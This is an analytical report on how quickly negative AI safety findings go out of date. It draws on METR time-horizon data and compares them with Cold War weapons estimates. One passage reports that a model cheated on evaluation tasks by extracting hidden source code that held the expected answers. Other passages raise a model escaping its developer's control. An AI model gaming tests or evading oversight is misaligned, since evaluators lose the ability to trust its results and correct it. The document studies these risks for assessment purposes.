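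Part of the spread comes from METR's choice of tasks. In January it enlarged the set from 170 to 228, and the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days. Estimates for older models went down and those for newer ones mostly went up, which made the trend steeper. METR had also re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, so the two trends do not cover quite the same systems. In March it corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent horizons by up to a fifth, which makes the 89-day figure somewhat doubtful. The trends over longer periods barely changed. Poleg, who keeps a public dashboard of METR's data, lists doubling times of about 188 days over the whole period and 129 days since 2023.

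Multiplying the horizon by a given factor is also harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models of early 2024 had horizons of a few minutes, so some of the rapid growth since then may come from passing through this easier range. That can't explain all of the growth, because the horizon still doubled about every four months between o3 and Claude Opus 4.6, both of which were well past 30 minutes.

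### Where the measurements stop working

METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it used until the autumn of 2026. Only 31 of those tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of them. In a progress report for February 2026, METR called the enlarged task set nearly saturated, meaning that the best models already passed almost every task in it.

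Near that ceiling, small choices in method can change the estimated horizon a lot. If METR leaves out the tasks that anyone can look up, about 15 percent of the total, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 drops from 12 hours to just over 7. If it instead counts the model as passing every task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon drops to 9 hours, even though the model's record has improved, because a few failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve and stretched it to the right. METR thinks task selection is the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction. In a January note for METR, one of the main researchers behind the method complained that many people overstate its precision.

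The clearest case is GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR evaluated in June 2026. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR therefore calculated the horizon in three ways:

| How METR treated the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
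| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | — |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, or about four and a half doublings. At four months per doubling, the choice of how to score cheating changes the result by the equivalent of a year and a half of progress.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend. That is reasonable if the trend holds, but an evaluator who relies on the trend is less likely to notice when a model breaks it.

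In November METR extended the series with tasks that would take people far longer and with more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026), citing The Information in the news article *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the horizon has kept growing exponentially, doubling about every 3.6 months, and that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. These figures are second-hand, and a new set of tasks can change the trend, as one did in January.

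In the new results, models did much worse on work that calls for judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A harm that depends on such judgment could be much further away than the headline time horizon suggests.

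Naam gives another reason for caution in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing, partly from internal OpenAI data, that METR's figures greatly overstate the length of task that AI can handle in real research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23 to 46 percent on real research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on those of four to eight hours.

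Fitting METR's curve to those four percentages allows a rough comparison of the two sets of results. On that fit, the 50 percent horizon for OpenAI's real work rose from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours, doubling about every five months. The level is far below a work week, but the pace is not very different. The 80 percent horizon rose only from about 13 to 16 minutes, which agrees with Naam's observation that it has grown very slowly. Four data points are weak evidence, particularly at lengths so far below the tasks OpenAI measured. Still, they suggest that the pace of change depends on how reliable a system must be before it becomes dangerous. An attacker who can retry easily has little need of an 80 percent success rate, but even that rate may be too low for a plan that must work the first time.

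### A simple shelf life

If capability doubles at a steady rate, we can use a few lines of algebra to estimate how long a negative finding will stay true. The formula below is this reference's own illustration and does not come from a published model.

Suppose that testers measure the best available system and find it below a threshold of harm. Let m be the safety margin, the threshold divided by the measured capability. Let e be the factor by which the test understated the system's real ability (e is not the mathematical constant here). The true margin is then m/e. If capability doubles every T months, the best system reaches the threshold after t months, where

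2^(t/T) = m/e, so t = T · log₂(m/e).

The clock starts on the day of the test, but readers can only use the finding once it appears. If publication takes L months, the shelf life that remains is

S = T · log₂(m/e) − L.

Suppose the threshold is eight times the measured capability, the test understates capability by a factor of two, and publication takes two months. The true margin is then fourfold, or two doublings. If capability doubles every four months, the finding stays true for six months after publication, and if it doubles every seven months, for a year. The next table keeps the eightfold margin and two-month delay but varies the understatement and the doubling time.

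| Doubling time | Test found everything (e = 1) | Test found half (e = 2) | Test found a quarter (e = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 7 months | 4 months | 1 month |
| 4 months | 10 months | 6 months | 2 months |
| 7 months | 19 months | 12 months | 5 months |

If e is as large as m, the system had reached the threshold by the day of the test, so the finding was never true.

Naam's argument implies that benchmark tasks can also overstate what systems do in practice, which would make e smaller than 1 and keep the finding true for longer. With e at one half and a doubling time of four months, the finding in the example would stay true for 14 months. Testers therefore can't assume that correcting e will always shorten this period.

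The delay L is usually the smallest term, but it is seldom zero. METR says a time-horizon evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks and may take longer to publish. It added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results on 8 May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced the model. In early September it had still not published a time horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. If capability doubles every four months and a finding has one doubling of margin left, each month of delay uses up a quarter of the time for which the finding holds.

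METR's series allows a rough check of the formula. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 5 hours and 20 minutes. Suppose a company had decided then that a danger began at 40 hours, a work week. The margin would have been 7.5, or 2.9 doublings. With a perfect test and the original seven-month trend, the company would have expected the finding to last about 20 months from that release. With a four-month trend, it would have expected just under 12. If the figures reported in November are right, GPT-6 Astra had reached 40 hours when OpenAI released it in September 2026, a little over nine months after Opus 4.5. The threshold is invented, and METR tested the two models on different tasks, so this is only a sanity check. In this example, a company using the older trend would have relied on the finding for about 11 months after it stopped being true.

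### Which mistakes cost the most

If testers miss half of a system's ability, it will reach the danger threshold one doubling time sooner than they predict, however large the margin. If ability doubles every four months, that is four months sooner. If they measure ability correctly but it doubles twice as fast as they assumed, the system will reach the threshold in half the predicted time, so this error takes away more time when the margin is larger. The two errors take away the same amount of time when the system appears to be two doublings below the threshold. The error in the doubling time matters more when the margin is larger than that, and less when it is smaller.

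Suppose testers measure a margin of 64, or six doublings, between a system's ability and the danger threshold. If ability doubles every four months, the system will reach the threshold in two years. If the testers missed half of the system's ability, it will get there in 20 months. If they instead missed that the doubling time had fallen to two months, it will get there in one year. With a measured margin of two, missing half of the ability is the larger error, because the system is already at the threshold. Missing the faster trend would still leave two of the expected four months.

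AISI's revision shows how a change in the trend can shorten a finding's shelf life. With the eightfold margin, twofold understatement and two-month delay used above, the shelf life is 14 months using AISI's November 2025 doubling time, but a little over seven months using its February 2026 doubling time. A policymaker who had relied on the first figure would have lost almost half the expected time within three months, even if every test result had been correct.

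The trend may be changing again. From August to October 2026, METR worked inside Anthropic to study how much AI speeds up the company's research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main conclusion, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR thought the true factor could be from 1.3 to 3. It attributed around 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. If AI systems help build their successors, the doubling time could keep shrinking while a negative finding is in force, and a formula with a constant T would give too long a shelf life. If the first of the two doublings in the worked example took four months and the second only two, the finding would last four months instead of six.

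Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR also acknowledges that its measure covers easily verified tasks, which may exaggerate the gain, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period.

Published estimates of the acceleration also rose quickly. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic estimated a speedup of 1.5 times or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in its documentation for a later model, Haiku 5.5. METR estimated about 1.9 in its report, which came out about six weeks after the Opus 5.5 documentation. METR's figure was higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released,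 so the rise in estimates does not mean that research sped up by that much in six weeks.

Testers can examine every AI product on the market and correctly conclude that none is dangerous while a company already has a stronger, unreleased model. This hardly matters for harms that outsiders might cause until the model is released. But some harms could begin inside the company, such as a model escaping control, and for these a finding based on public models may be out of date before testing starts.

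### One fixed model

For a finding about a single model, the doubling time drops out. Let g be the factor by which later non-model gains, such as a better scaffold, raise what people can get from that model. The finding holds while

e · g < m.

If the margin is eightfold and the test found half of the model's ability, the finding holds until somebody improves the model's performance fourfold. The inequality does not include time, so the finding could fail within weeks if thousands of people are trying to improve the model, or last indefinitely if nobody is.

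The three factors must use the same scale. If a method improves a model as much as a twentyfold increase in training would, the model's time horizon does not necessarily become twenty times longer, so testers can't simply insert a published gain into the inequality.

### How a stockpile differs

In a weapons estimate based on steady production, the stockpile grows in a straight line rather than doubling at regular intervals. The state in the earlier example needs 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and makes 2 kilograms a month. If it has an eighth of the material, it needs about 11 more months. An AI system at an eighth of a threshold, with a doubling time of four months, needs 12. The two times are similar, but mistakes in the estimates affect them differently.

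If the state secretly has twice as much uranium as analysts believed, the remaining time falls by only about a month and a half, because the stock is still small. A twofold error in the uranium count becomes serious only when the stock is large. If the AI system is twice as capable as testers believed, the remaining time falls by four months. Doubling the rate halves the remaining time in both cases, but a state usually has to install more or better centrifuges to do that.

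Halfway through the remaining time, the state has 56 percent of the uranium it needs, while the AI system is at 35 percent of its threshold. Four months before the end, the state has about 68 percent and the AI system is at 50 percent. An official used to stockpiles could assume that an AI system at half the dangerous level is only about halfway there, when it needs just one more doubling, which takes four months.

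Iran's case shows how slowly a weapons program can move, since the reported US estimate stayed the same from the aftermath of the June 2025 strikes to May 2026. By contrast, METR's time horizon for the best measured AI model grew about sixfold between April 2025 and February 2026.

### Where the formula breaks down

Harm thresholds rarely lie on a scale that anyone has measured. Time horizons are measured in hours, but nobody knows how long a model's time horizon on hacking tasks must be before it can disable a hospital. AISI says its results do not show when AI will reach any particular threshold, or how well AI's skills would work against defended systems. If experts disagree by a factor of four about where the danger begins, their estimates are two doublings apart, and better testing will not settle the disagreement.

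A saturated test leaves the margin uncertain even when the threshold is clear. If a test cannot measure horizons above 16 hours and a model reaches that limit, its true horizon could be 16 hours or 100. Testers then know only that the margin is at most the threshold divided by 16. The formula therefore gives the longest time the finding could last, and the real time may be shorter by an unknown amount.

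Capability also increases in steps, because it becomes available when a developer releases a model. A smooth doubling curve is an average over these steps. A negative finding therefore holds until a particular release and then fails at once. The measured horizon more than doubled between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months apart. A forecaster who had just predicted a horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026 conceded the error within about a month, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. If the horizon doubled every four months, a negative finding with a true margin of two should have lasted four months, but the release of Opus 4.6 alone would have ended it.

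Better defenses can work in the other direction by raising the level of ability an attacker needs. AISI reports that defenders have made significant advances in finding software flaws with recent models, and they can repair those flaws before anyone exploits them. If defenses double the required ability every D months, and D is longer than T, the shelf life becomes

S = log₂(m/e) / (1/T − 1/D) − L.

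If AI capabilities double every four months and defenses double every eight, the finding in the worked example stays true for 14 months instead of six. If defenses improve as fast as AI does, the best system never reaches the threshold. The eight-month figure is invented, since nobody has measured how fast defenses improve on this scale. The AISI exercises in which models took over corporate networks had no active defenders, so a real target may already be harder than those results imply. But defenses differ widely between organizations, and an attacker can choose a company that has not patched its systems for years.

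### Why negative findings expire sooner

One genuine success in a realistic test is enough to show that someone can use a model to complete a dangerous task, and a better scaffold discovered next month won't change that. A finding that a model is not dangerous, however, has to hold for every method an attacker might try, including methods nobody has invented yet. If the finding is about the best available AI, it also has to hold for future models for as long as people rely on it. Each new release or published technique could therefore overturn it.

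Technical progress also weakens a finding that the best system is below the threshold, because it shrinks the margin. The formula gives no expiry date for a finding that the best system is already above the threshold, since progress only takes it further above. This can favor a cautious judgment, as with OpenAI's precautionary High classification. Even if none of its models had really reached High in February 2026, one had gone beyond it by September. If the company had mistakenly announced that its best model was below High, further progress would only have increased the error.

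Positive findings can still be wrong or go out of date. If METR had counted GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating as success, it would have estimated the model's horizon at more than 270 hours, which the model may never have reached. A finding about a closed model may also stop applying when the developer withdraws the model. In January 2026, METR could not re-estimate the horizons of some older models because they were no longer publicly available. But a successor usually has the same capability, and nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

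Weapons programs can lose capability much more easily than AI systems can. Bombing can wreck an enrichment plant, and a government can ship its uranium abroad or give up its program, as Iraq did. A finding that a state is dangerous therefore needs renewal almost as much as a finding that it is not. A finding that the best available AI is dangerous usually fails only if the test was misleading or potential victims have become harder to attack.

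## Which lessons from weapons timeline estimates apply to AI?

Weapons analysts' most useful habit for AI assessors to copy is scoring past judgments, because AI forecasts can prove right or wrong within months. The analysts' best-known maxim is the hardest to apply to AI because it assumes that capability is the part of a threat that changes slowly. AI assessors can still estimate when a danger will arrive by tracking one scarce input or counting the months from someone's decision, if they change what they measure. The past balance of false alarms and missed warnings in weapons estimates is almost no guide to which way AI forecasts will err.

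### Capabilities and intentions

Defense planners often say that capabilities change slowly while intentions can change overnight. The saying is closely related to an older military rule that intelligence officers should report what an enemy can do and not guess what he will do. *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002) traces the rule to the needs of field commanders. A commander who has prepared for everything the enemy can do can survive a wrong guess about the enemy's plans. In November 1950, American and allied forces in Korea advanced without defenses against a Chinese attack because their leaders assumed China did not intend to intervene. The Chinese offensive that followed nearly destroyed them.

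The CIA took over the rule from the military soon after the agency was founded in 1947. Smith, in *Notes on 'Capabilities' in National Intelligence*, defined a capability as something a foreign nation has the power to do that would affect American security. He thought analysts could usually establish that a country was physically unable to do something, but rarely that it was politically or morally unable. Few people, he pointed out, would have expected Tito to turn against Stalin or the United States to give up isolationism. He therefore advised analysts to call many courses of action unlikely, but none impossible if the country had the physical means. *Notes on Intelligence Estimates*, a reply to Smith's article, objected that military doctrine also called for estimating the relative probability of each course of action when the evidence allowed it.

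US intelligence agencies continued to emphasize capability. *The US Intelligence Community's Assessments of Soviet Intentions* covers American estimates from 1977 to 1980 and concludes that efforts to understand Soviet political intentions played no significant part in how the agencies judged the threat.

Australia based much of its defense planning on how long it takes to build military capability. According to a speech published by the Australian Army (2026), a 1986 government review found that a country in the region would need at least ten years to develop the means to threaten Australia. The idea went back to planning papers from the early 1970s. According to Defence Connect's *Did we really 'lose' our 10-year warning time?*, planners reasoned in those papers that no neighbor had the ships, aircraft and transportable forces for a sustained attack, and that any of them would need many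 years to build these. Planners did not have to know whether a neighbor would turn hostile, because even a hostile neighbor would need a decade to become a threat.

In 2020 the Australian government decided that it could no longer rely on this warning time. ASPI (2021), an Australian research institute, explained that there might still be some warning of a conflict, but it could be much shorter and ambiguous. According to Air University's *Australia's Defense Strategy*, this meant the country had to be ready in advance instead of counting on having a long time to build up its forces once a threat emerged.

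Australia could once count on long warning of a threat but later could not, and governments facing AI have never had such warning. If the best systems can cross a threshold within months, nobody can safely wait until a capability appears to start preparing for it.

Analysts of AI also lose a valuable clue to intentions. Grabo, who spent most of her career on warnings of attack, thought that an extraordinary military build-up was often the best single sign that a state meant to fight, because states seldom pay for one without expecting to use it. In the spring of 1944, German commanders could tell from the forces gathered in Britain that an invasion was coming. Someone who plans to misuse an AI model may only need to download its weights and copy a published scaffold. This costs little, and thousands of harmless people do it too. A developer's spending on chips is easier to see, but it reflects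 the company's desire for a better model and doesn't help analysts identify who will misuse it.

Smith's division between what analysts can and can't establish is also less helpful for AI, because physical inability, which was supposed to be the easy part, is the hardest thing to establish for an AI system.

But capability was harder to measure than the maxim suggests. Grabo found that in nearly every recent case she could check, analysts had underestimated the size of a build-up. The Chinese force in Manchuria before the 1950 offensive was probably at least double most estimates. In the Vietnam War, analysts had little doubt that North Vietnam meant to move supplies south through Laos, but they struggled to estimate how much arrived. She concluded that analysts should judge intentions in light of capabilities and never assess either alone.

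For some AI harms, intentions may now change more slowly than capabilities. The number of people who want to start an epidemic probably changes less from year to year than the help a model could give them. An assessor could then start with the groups known to have such aims and ask what each new system adds to their abilities. This would not work for states, whose leaders can still change their minds quickly. It also would not work for an AI system that might act on its own, because further training can change both a model's tendencies and its abilities.

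The old doctrine's distinction between gross and net capability applies to AI unchanged. Smith defined gross capability as what a country could do if nobody opposed it, and net capability as what it could do against opposition. He complained that estimates often blurred the two. For example, a statement that Soviet armies could "overrun" Europe left unclear whether anyone would be fighting back. AI evaluations mostly measure gross capability, as when models in AISI's tests took over undefended simulated networks. A company that patches its systems lowers the net capability of an attacker's AI but not its gross capability. Two assessors may disagree about whether a model is dangerous only because one is measuring gross capability and the other net.

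### A date from one scarce input

American analysts expected the first Soviet bomb about four years later than it came, largely because they believed the Soviets were short of uranium ore. After the first test, they still misjudged what they couldn't observe. According to Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, an August 1950 CIA memorandum credited the Soviets with 25 atomic bombs when they had no stockpile of ready weapons. By the mid-1950s, American intelligence agencies were again underestimating Soviet uranium.

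The amount of uranium that one weapon needs in the breakout formula stays much the same while the plant is running, but better training methods keep reducing the computing needed for a given level of AI performance. This weakens AI timeline estimates based on chips and training compute. Like uranium, these appeal to analysts because they are scarce, expensive and at least partly countable. An analyst might estimate how much computing a dangerous model would need, compare this with what a country owns, and conclude that the country is years away, even though the estimate of computing needed may soon be too high.

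A small calculation shows how much this matters. Let N be the computing that would train a model of the feared ability with today's methods, and let K be the computing that the country has. Suppose that better methods halve the requirement every h months. Even if the country never obtains another chip, it reaches the threshold after

t = h · log₂(N/K)

months. If it has an eighth of the computing it needs, and the requirement halves every eight months, it gets there in two years. An analyst who kept N fixed would have said that it could never get there without more chips. (The numbers are invented, and a real country would probably be acquiring chips too, which would shorten the time further.)

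Even a correct value of N applies only to those who train a model from scratch. Someone who steals a model's weights or downloads an open-weight model needs no training compute. The supply of training compute therefore limits who can build the first dangerous system much more than who can have one later.

Analysts can also make the opposite mistake and assume that a rival will produce everything it can. After the Soviets tested an intercontinental missile in 1957, American analysts projected that they would have 100 in service by mid-1959 and up to 500 by mid-1961. The actual number in 1961 was four. Smith thought the projections were probably based mainly on leading American missile experts' opinions about how many missiles a country could manufacture in a given time after a successful test. The experts may well have been right about manufacturing capacity, but the Soviet leaders had decided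 to wait for a better missile, as satellite photographs made clear in 1961. Similarly, a developer with enough chips to train a dangerous model may instead use them to serve its customers.

An input can still help set a range if analysts check it against independent evidence and take that evidence seriously, which they failed to do with the calcium shipments of 1947. A similar case in AI would be a model that performs better than its developer's known computing power seems to permit. Analysts would be sensible to doubt their estimate of the computing power, or of how much the model needed, before doubting the performance.

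### So many months from a decision

Weapons analysts can estimate how long the work would take after a decision to build, without having to predict whether a leader will order it. For AI, it is much less clear whose decision the estimate should count from.

The developer's decision to train a new model is the nearest equivalent to a leader's order, but it is rarely a decision to create a particular danger. Developers train general-purpose models to be better at many things, some of which may turn out to be harmful. Testers sometimes discover an ability only after release. If nobody set out to produce that ability, there was no decision for analysts to detect or for a government to deter, and there is no interval between decision and capability to estimate.

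The attacker's decision is a better starting point, and a recent experiment comes close to measuring the time from such a decision directly. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a randomized trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus in the cells. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use several AI models available in the summer of 2025, some of them with their biological safeguards removed. All three tasks were completed by 6.6 percent of the internet group and 5.2 percent of the group with AI, a difference that was not statistically significant.

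In the weapons analysts' format, the result is that about one novice in twenty could complete these tasks within eight weeks of starting, using the AI models of mid-2025. A real attacker would need longer, because Active Site supplied all the materials and the core tasks are only part of the work. A weapons estimate in this form can stay valid for years if the facilities don't change, but the AI estimate has to state the date of the models, and somebody has to repeat the trial, or at least reconsider it, when much better models appear.

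The trial also avoids an old problem with conditional estimates. Smith noted that analysts often wrote that if one thing happened, another would probably follow. When the first thing never happened, nobody could check the second, as with the British estimate for India in 1965. In a trial, the experimenters themselves decide to start the work, so they find out how long it takes.

This does not help with a model that might cause harm on its own, for example by copying itself or escaping its developer's control. No attacker has to decide anything, and the danger could begin as soon as the model has the ability and the opportunity. For such harms, it makes more sense to count from an event the developer can observe, such as the start of a training run or the first time staff give the model access to internal systems. Tests that begin only when the developer is ready to sell the model may come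 too late.

### Which way forecasts err

Scholars disagree about whether intelligence agencies more often overestimated or underestimated their rivals. According to Garthoff, the same American agencies made large errors in both directions about one country within a single decade. This history therefore doesn't justify lowering every alarming AI forecast.

| Soviet force | American estimate | What happened |
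|---|---|---|
| Heavy bombers | 700 to 800, in projections of 1955–57 | never more than 150, plus 50 fitted out as tankers |
| Jet medium bombers | about 700 by 1958 | more than twice as many by 1960 |
| Tankers for refueling in the air | 850 by 1959 | no more than about 70 |
| Intercontinental missile launchers | up to 500 by mid-1961 | 4 in 1961 |
| Medium- and intermediate-range missile launchers | 250 by mid-1961, then level | 709 by mid-1964 |

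Analysts overestimated the Soviet weapons that could reach the United States and underestimated those aimed at Europe and Asia. Garthoff attributes much of this to "mirror-imaging", assuming that the other side shares one's own priorities. American planners cared most about intercontinental weapons and regarded the rest as peripheral, while Soviet planners had American bases and NATO forces close to their borders.

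A second influence pushed estimates only toward overstating the threat. Analysts who were unsure often leaned toward the worst plausible case because they thought an underestimate could bring disaster, while an overestimate would only lead to unnecessary precautions. In *Thoughts on Threat Assessment in Cyberspace*, Lin expects the same from assessments of cyber threats, where hard information is scarce and there are many pressures to assume the worst.

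These causes are specific to the study of rival states. Many of the false alarms of the 1950s concerned countries that could have built a bomb but chose not to. AI assessors have their own sources of error, such as weak elicitation, an outdated doubling time, or a test that doesn't resemble the real harm. Companies that assess their own products also have commercial reasons to find them safe, while an intelligence agency assessing a rival has no such incentive. Because the causes of error differ, the error rate of weapons estimates can't be applied to AI assessments.

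AI forecasts have a short record of their own, and it contains striking errors in both directions.

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters when AI would reach certain abilities. Respondents answered between December 2024 and February 2025, according to WISH Pittsburgh. The median respondent thought AI would not match the best of five teams of virologists on a test about troubleshooting laboratory experiments until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had matched that team by April 2025. The institute, which ran the survey, thinks AI had probably also reached another of the listed abilities, giving strong answers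 to long-form questions about biological threats.

The experts' median estimate of the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3 percent, and it rose fivefold, to 1.5 percent, if AI could match the virologists. But they wrongly thought that AI was at least five years from doing so.

The forecasts for Active Site's laboratory trial were wrong in the opposite direction. Parry and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results before anyone knew them.

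| Group | Internet only (median forecast) | With AI (median forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median respondent expected AI to more than double the success rate, but it made no measurable difference. The virologists, who knew the laboratory work best, made the least accurate predictions. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, though the groups were small and the differences between them could be partly due to chance.

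The two studies suggest that experts underestimated how soon AI would do well on a written test and overestimated how much it would help a novice with lab work. METR found a similar divide between tasks that are easy to verify and work that calls for judgment. A correction therefore has to be specific to the kind of thing being forecast. An assessor who had learned from the first study to expect everything sooner would have overestimated the help to novices even more.

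The studies also raise a doubt about "what if" questions. The earlier experts gave a baseline risk of 0.3 percent for a large human-caused outbreak, and a risk of 1.5 percent if AI matched the virologists. AI had done so by the time the panel for the laboratory trial made its forecast, yet that panel's median risk for 2028 was also 0.3 percent. The two forecasts don't necessarily conflict, because the panels were different and the second counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage as well as those with 100,000 deaths. Still, people may worry much less about a threshold once AI has passed it and nothing terrible has followed. They may be right to worry less, if the test was a poor guide to danger, or they may be complacent.

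After seeing the trial's results, 26 of the 65 people who took a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 did not change it and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell only from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Respondents expected 7 percent of novices with AI to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. If a repeat found that AI raised the success rate from 5 to 25 percent, their median estimate of the risk would rise to 0.7 percent.

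Long-range forecasts that predict an ability too late can also be proved wrong sooner than those that predict it too early. If experts expect an AI ability after 2030 and it arrives in 2025, the error is clear in 2025, but if they expect it in 2031 and it arrives in 2040, nobody will know they were wrong before 2031. A tally today of recent long-range forecasts will therefore exaggerate how often forecasters underestimate AI.

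### Learning from mistakes

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman 2025) measures how badly officials judge uncertainty when nobody tracks their accuracy. Friedman surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners at four defense colleges. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined. Together they made more than 60,000 judgments.

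When the officials gave a statement a 90 percent chance of being true, it was true 57 percent of the time. Even when they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have earned by answering "50 percent" to every question, and 68 percent of them scored worse than 0.250. The statements they rated as more likely were true more often, so they did know something, but their overconfidence canceled out the benefit. Ninety-six percent of them would have scored better if they had been less certain in every answer.

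They also tended to overestimate the chance of whatever the question described. Friedman asked some officials for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two averages should have added up to 100 percent. Across 280 questions of this kind, they added up to 110 percent. An organization may therefore get different answers if it asks its experts "Could this model help an attacker?" than if it asks "Is this model too weak to help an attacker?" It could put each version to half of the experts and compare the answers.

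A short warning partly corrected the bias. Randomly selected officials spent about two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident and would have done better by being more cautious. They scored 0.274 on average, against 0.291 for the others (lower is better), and nearly all of the improvement came from giving less extreme answers. Answering "50 percent" every time would still have scored better.

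These were quick survey answers, not finished intelligence estimates, which many people work on. In an earlier study that Friedman cites, Mandel and Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit and found the analysts too cautious. The officials Friedman surveyed each took only one survey, so his experiment doesn't show what repeated feedback would do. The best evidence of its effect in weapons intelligence is still the improvement Miller found in American judgments on proliferation.

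AI assessors could get feedback much sooner than most weapons analysts did. The Soviet examples below come from Smith.

| Forecast | When made | Expected date | Actual date | Time until it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet jet medium bombers | 1950 | 1952 | 1954 | 4 years |
| Soviet intercontinental missile | 1954 | about 1963, or 1960 at the earliest | 1960 | 6 years |
| Soviet defense against missiles | 1959 | 1963 to 1966 | 1968 | 9 years |
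| AI matches the top team of virologists on a test | winter of 2024–25 | after 2030 | by April 2025 | a few months |

An analyst who in 1959 forecast a date for the Soviet missile defense system might have changed jobs before anyone could tell how far off that date was. The people who predicted the results of the laboratory trial learned them about three months later, and most then answered the same questions again.

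How an organization scores forecasts affects what its forecasters learn. *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* (Friedman and Zeckhauser 2012) shows that a batting average, the share of judgments that turned out right, is a poor measure because it rewards analysts for hiding their doubts. Suppose an analyst thinks an event has a 60 percent chance of happening. If she predicts that it will happen and gets one point when she is right, she can expect 0.6 points. If she instead says "60 percent" and gets 0.6 points when the event happens and 0.4 when it doesn't, she can expect only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points.

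The Brier score reverses the incentive. For an honest answer of 60 percent, her expected penalty is

0.6 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0)² = 0.24.

If she claims to be certain, it is 0.4 × 1 = 0.40, which is worse.

The share of correct judgments is a particularly misleading measure when dangerous cases are rare. If one model in twenty is dangerous, a tester who declares all twenty safe is right 95 percent of the time but misses the dangerous one. Smith made a similar complaint about intelligence estimates. He guessed that the great majority of their judgments were correct, but thought most were too easy to deserve credit, and he compared their record to the batting average of a major league team playing amateurs on a sandlot. For AI, this means giving most weight to judgments about models that were close to a threshold, and little to judgments about small models that nobody worried about.

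Many AI findings are also too vague to score. When a company says that it "cannot rule out" that a model would help a novice, no later event can prove the statement wrong. Miller left similarly vague intelligence judgments out of his count. The finding could be scored if the company gave a probability and a date and described a test.

Negative findings are the hardest to learn from, since waiting does not show whether they were correct. If testers report that a model can't carry out some attack and no attack follows, they may have been right, or nobody may have tried, or someone may have succeeded unnoticed. They can find out only by retesting the same model with better methods.

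## Is the contrast between fast AI and slow weapons overstated?

The contrast is partly overstated. Developers need huge data centers to train frontier models, and the AI systems of mid-2025 gave novices little measurable help in a laboratory. Overall AI progress has also been steadier than its speed suggests, and the Soviet Union hid the size of its biological weapons program for more than a decade. But an attack that needs only software can use existing models, and anyone can download models about as good as the best closed ones were four to seven months earlier.

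### Chips, power and buildings

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialized chips, along with buildings, cooling and a great deal of electricity. A developer has to arrange all this long before training starts, and a large site is hard to hide from satellites or the local power company. These sites would then be a bottleneck for AI much as enrichment plants are for nuclear weapons, and analysts could estimate when the next generation of models will arrive by watching construction. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a paper from Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, suggests that a state's advantage may soon depend less on scarce experts than on plentiful computing and energy (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025).

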